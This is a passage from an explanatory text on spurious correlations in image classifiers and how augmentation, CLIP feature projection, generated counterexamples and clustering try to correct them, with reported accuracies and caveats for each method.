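The network receives the object's name and position but not its appearance, so the new examples need no new pictures.

The researchers scored the model by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100. The score rises when the model finds more real interactions and falls when it reports false ones. With one version of the object detector, five replacements per example raised the score from 12.7 to 14.4 on all interactions and from 7.6 to 9.8 on the rare ones. With seven replacements, the score on rare interactions fell to 7.1, below the 7.6 with none. When the team grouped the objects with either of two other algorithms, the overall score still improved, but the score on rare interactions stayed at about 7.5. The gain on rare interactions, where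 the method should help most, therefore depended on the settings.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the method corrects a skew. They measured the bias towards an action v with an object o as

b(v, o) = (number of examples of v with o) / (number of examples of any action with o)

If a dataset has 200 interactions with horses and 55 of them are riding, the bias towards riding is 55/200 = 0.275. A model's bias is calculated the same way from its answers and should match the bias of the test set. For each of two pairs, riding a horse and holding a cup, the team made two skewed training sets. In one, the object appeared only with actions other than the one in the pair, and in the other, it appeared only with the action in the pair.

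| Pair | Bias in the test set | Training examples of the pair | Model's bias, original data | Model's bias, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding a horse | 0.275 | None | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Riding a horse | 0.275 | The only action with horses | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Holding a cup | 0.305 | None | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| Holding a cup | 0.305 | The only action with cups | 0.513 | 0.500 |

All four changes are in the right direction, but each closes only 4% to 11% of the distance to the test set's bias. The team used one replacement per example here, so using more might have had a larger effect. The measure counts answers whether or not they are correct, so a model could move closer to the right proportion without becoming more accurate.

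Replacing an object with a similar one can also produce false examples. Bansal and colleagues point out that people blow on a cake but not on a doughnut. One of their groups contained horses, camels, rhinoceroses and dinosaurs, so the method could turn a person riding a horse into a person riding a rhinoceros. HELP avoided such mistakes because logic determined its labels, but KIM's knowledge base may have caused similar ones.

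### Using words to separate the core feature from the shortcut

CLIP represents images and text as lists of numbers in a shared space, so a class name can indicate which part of an image's features relates to the class. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses this to find counterexamples without group labels for the training data:

1. Use CLIP to turn each class name into a direction in the shared space.
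2. Remove the part of each image's features that lies along those directions.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining features. It has to rely mainly on things such as the background, so its mistakes indicate which images are counterexamples.
4. Use those mistakes to divide the images into groups, then train a final classifier that corrects for the groups' sizes.

For a single direction t of length 1 and image features x, removing the class leaves

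x′ = x − (x · t) t

Suppose the first of two features measures how much an image looks like a waterbird and the second measures how much water it shows. If an image has features (0.8, 0.6), removing the component along the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.6), which represents only the water.

In Just Train Twice, by contrast, the first model may learn part of the core feature and so get some counterexamples right. On Waterbirds, the classifier in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* found more of the worst-group examples than earlier methods, with fewer false matches. The paper also reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no group labels in training. The final step is still a form of balancing, so language mainly helps identify which examples need more weight.

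The method works best if the text direction for "waterbird" does not also encode water. This may not hold, since *PRISM* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the spurious correlations in images also occur in text. If they do, removing the class direction would also remove part of the background. *PRISM* tries to use this overlap by having a language model identify spurious correlations in text, then removing them from the image features. Removing a shortcut this way is risky, since similar methods lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

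*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses written descriptions to supply missing group labels. A model compares each image with descriptions of the second attribute, such as the background, and the method then gives more weight to the groups with more errors. People don't have to label thousands of images, but the descriptions must still name the right attribute.

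### Drawing the missing pictures

The 64 edited photographs of women showed that altered images can remove a skew from a small dataset. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, automated a similar idea and applied it to larger datasets. To make a waterbird on land, their system starts with a picture of a landbird on land and replaces the bird:

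1. Learn a made-up word for each class from 20 to 40 pictures, so that the image generator Stable Diffusion can draw that class.
2. Choose the training images with the lowest loss, which mostly fit the dominant pattern.
3. Use a second model to outline the object in each image.
4. Have Stable Diffusion draw an object of the other class inside the outline, leaving the background unchanged.
5. Discard failures. An image fails if the original classifier is still too confident in the old class, or if the redrawn area contributes too little to its score for the new class.
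6. Retrain the classifier on the original and generated images together.

They compared the results with published scores for deep feature reweighting (DFR) on balanced real images. One dataset was MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose training images show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | DFR | Generated counterexamples |
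|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 74.6% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 90.2% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 42.2% | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| CelebA | Average | 96.0% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| MetaShift | Worst group | 67.0% | 72.8% | 81.2% |
| MetaShift | Average | 73.9% | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Generated images did no better than balancing on Waterbirds and did worse on CelebA, where average accuracy also fell nearly nine points below ordinary training. They did clearly better on MetaShift. A likely reason is that MetaShift's test images show cats and dogs with shelves, which don't appear in the training images. Reweighting can't add new settings, and the validation set that DFR uses has only 81 images. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) also reports that generated images, combined with Just Train Twice, beat methods that use group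 labels by 4.9 points on MetaShift.

The discarding step was important because the generator often failed. On MetaShift, the system discarded 299 of the 400 dog pictures it had tried to turn into cats, mostly because the dog was tiny or missing from the original. Keeping the failures lowered worst-group accuracy by about four points on CelebA and by less than two on the other datasets.

The system doesn't use group labels for training images, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues needed them for validation data because they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the result varied between 89.9% and 93.0% depending on how many pictures they used to learn each class's word, and they published the highest figure. Its tie with DFR may therefore slightly overstate how well the system performs.

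### Finding the missing group automatically

A system that doesn't know which groups are missing can still look for rare kinds of image. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, used CLIP's features to sort the images in each class into clusters, on the assumption that images with the same background or other shortcut often look alike. They gave each cluster its own made-up word and trained Stable Diffusion to draw a class in the style of a given cluster. After merging clusters that were nearly the same, they generated more images for the smaller ones. In the simplest version, cluster k supplies a share of

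(1/N_k) / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_q)

where N_k is the number of real images in cluster k and q is the number of clusters. With one cluster of 1,000 images and one of 25, the small cluster would supply about 98% of the generated images.

They trained a classifier on the real and generated images together. They then generated a second set with equal numbers of images from every merged cluster and used it for DFR instead of real images with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the separate parts of the method.

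| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Adding generic generated images of each class | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Adding generated images of rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on a balanced generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Adding rare clusters and retraining the last layer | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
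| DFR with real images and group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement came from balancing. On CelebA, retraining the last layer accounts for 38 of the 41 points gained, while the new training images alone added about five. Figures collected by Luo and colleagues show the same pattern for an earlier method, ASPIRE. Its generated images gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.5% on CelebA, and combining them with DFR raised it to 85.5%. Generated images seem most useful here as a substitute for group labels, though real images with group labels were still a few points better on Waterbirds and CelebA.

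Some of these differences are too small to rank the methods, because results for the same method vary between papers. For example, Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds, while *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports 91.4%. The figures for retraining on generated sets are also the best of three set sizes. On MetaShift, the smallest set gave 62.6%, lower than ordinary training, and someone without group labels would have trouble choosing a size.

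Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters reflect harmless differences in pose or lighting and aren't counterexamples. On Waterbirds, though, the method found two clusters of only 25 images each in which the bird and background didn't match. Delzer and Bender, however, failed to recover the hair-colour groups in CelebA by clustering.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and a language model to find unexpected features that predict which images a vision language model will retrieve. It needs no group labels and often identified these features better than the methods it was compared with, but the comparison did not test whether the biases it finds can then be corrected.

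*Escaping the SpuriVerse* uses generated images to test whether suspected features mislead vision language models. The researchers started with questions that models got wrong, such as one where an umbrella led a model to answer "rainy" despite visible sunshine. GPT-4o wrote one description of a scene with the suspected feature and one without it, and Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures from each. The researchers kept a case if any model's accuracy differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two sets. With only ten pictures per set, a model that is right half the time on both would meet this threshold by chance about 13% of the time, and testing several models raises that chance.

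These methods miss different things. Clustering can find only what is in the data, while an ontology can reveal a missing case, but only if someone has listed it. A caption-based method is also likely to miss shortcuts that people wouldn't mention when describing a picture, such as the scanner traces in X-rays and the difference between colour channels in the tinted cat and dog images.

### When the generator adds a skew

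Generated images can create a shortcut. Suppose someone generates 21,493 blond men for CelebA, enough to match the number of blond women, and no other images. About 94% of the blond men would then be generated, while every man who isn't blond would be real. A model could classify nearly all the men in the training set correctly by detecting traces of the generator, then fail on real blond men. The same problem arises when researchers pool X-rays from two hospitals with different disease rates.

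*From Fake to Real* (2023) avoids this by training a model first on generated images with equal numbers in each group, then on the real images. The real images still contain the original skew, and the paper acknowledges that the model may relearn it, so engineers can add another correction, such as reweighting, during the second stage. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also trains on generated images first and real ones second, because the generated images alone couldn't fully remove the bias.

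This order of training worked better in a medical experiment. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) pretrained a disease classifier on generated images with equal numbers from each demographic group, then fine-tuned it on 585 real ones, 1% of the real training set. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the worst group scored 0.52, compared with 0.17 after training on all the real data and 0.20 after training on a balanced version of it. The figure of 585 excludes any real images used to train the generator, so it understates how much real data the whole process needed.

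In the same experiment, the average score was about 0.12 lower when the generated images had the same skew as the real data than when they were balanced, however much of the real data the researchers used for fine-tuning, including all of it. This doesn't fit the rule that fine-tuning removes the effect of pretraining on familiar kinds of input. A low learning rate during fine-tuning may explain the mismatch, as it did for CLIP with the spurious tint.

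Even when the requests are balanced, a generator can fail on the unusual cases that a dataset needs, as with the five-circle Audi logo. An automatic check may miss these failures if the model doing the checking has the same bias.

People's knowledge is skewed too. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) showed online workers images made from random noise and asked which ones looked like a given object. Averaging the chosen images gave a rough template of what the workers expected the object to look like, and adding such templates to a classifier often helped when it had only a few real examples. But for a sports ball, workers in India tended to choose reddish images, while workers in the United States tended to choose brown or orange ones. The researchers suggest that the Indian workers had cricket balls in mind and the Americans basketballs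 or American footballs.
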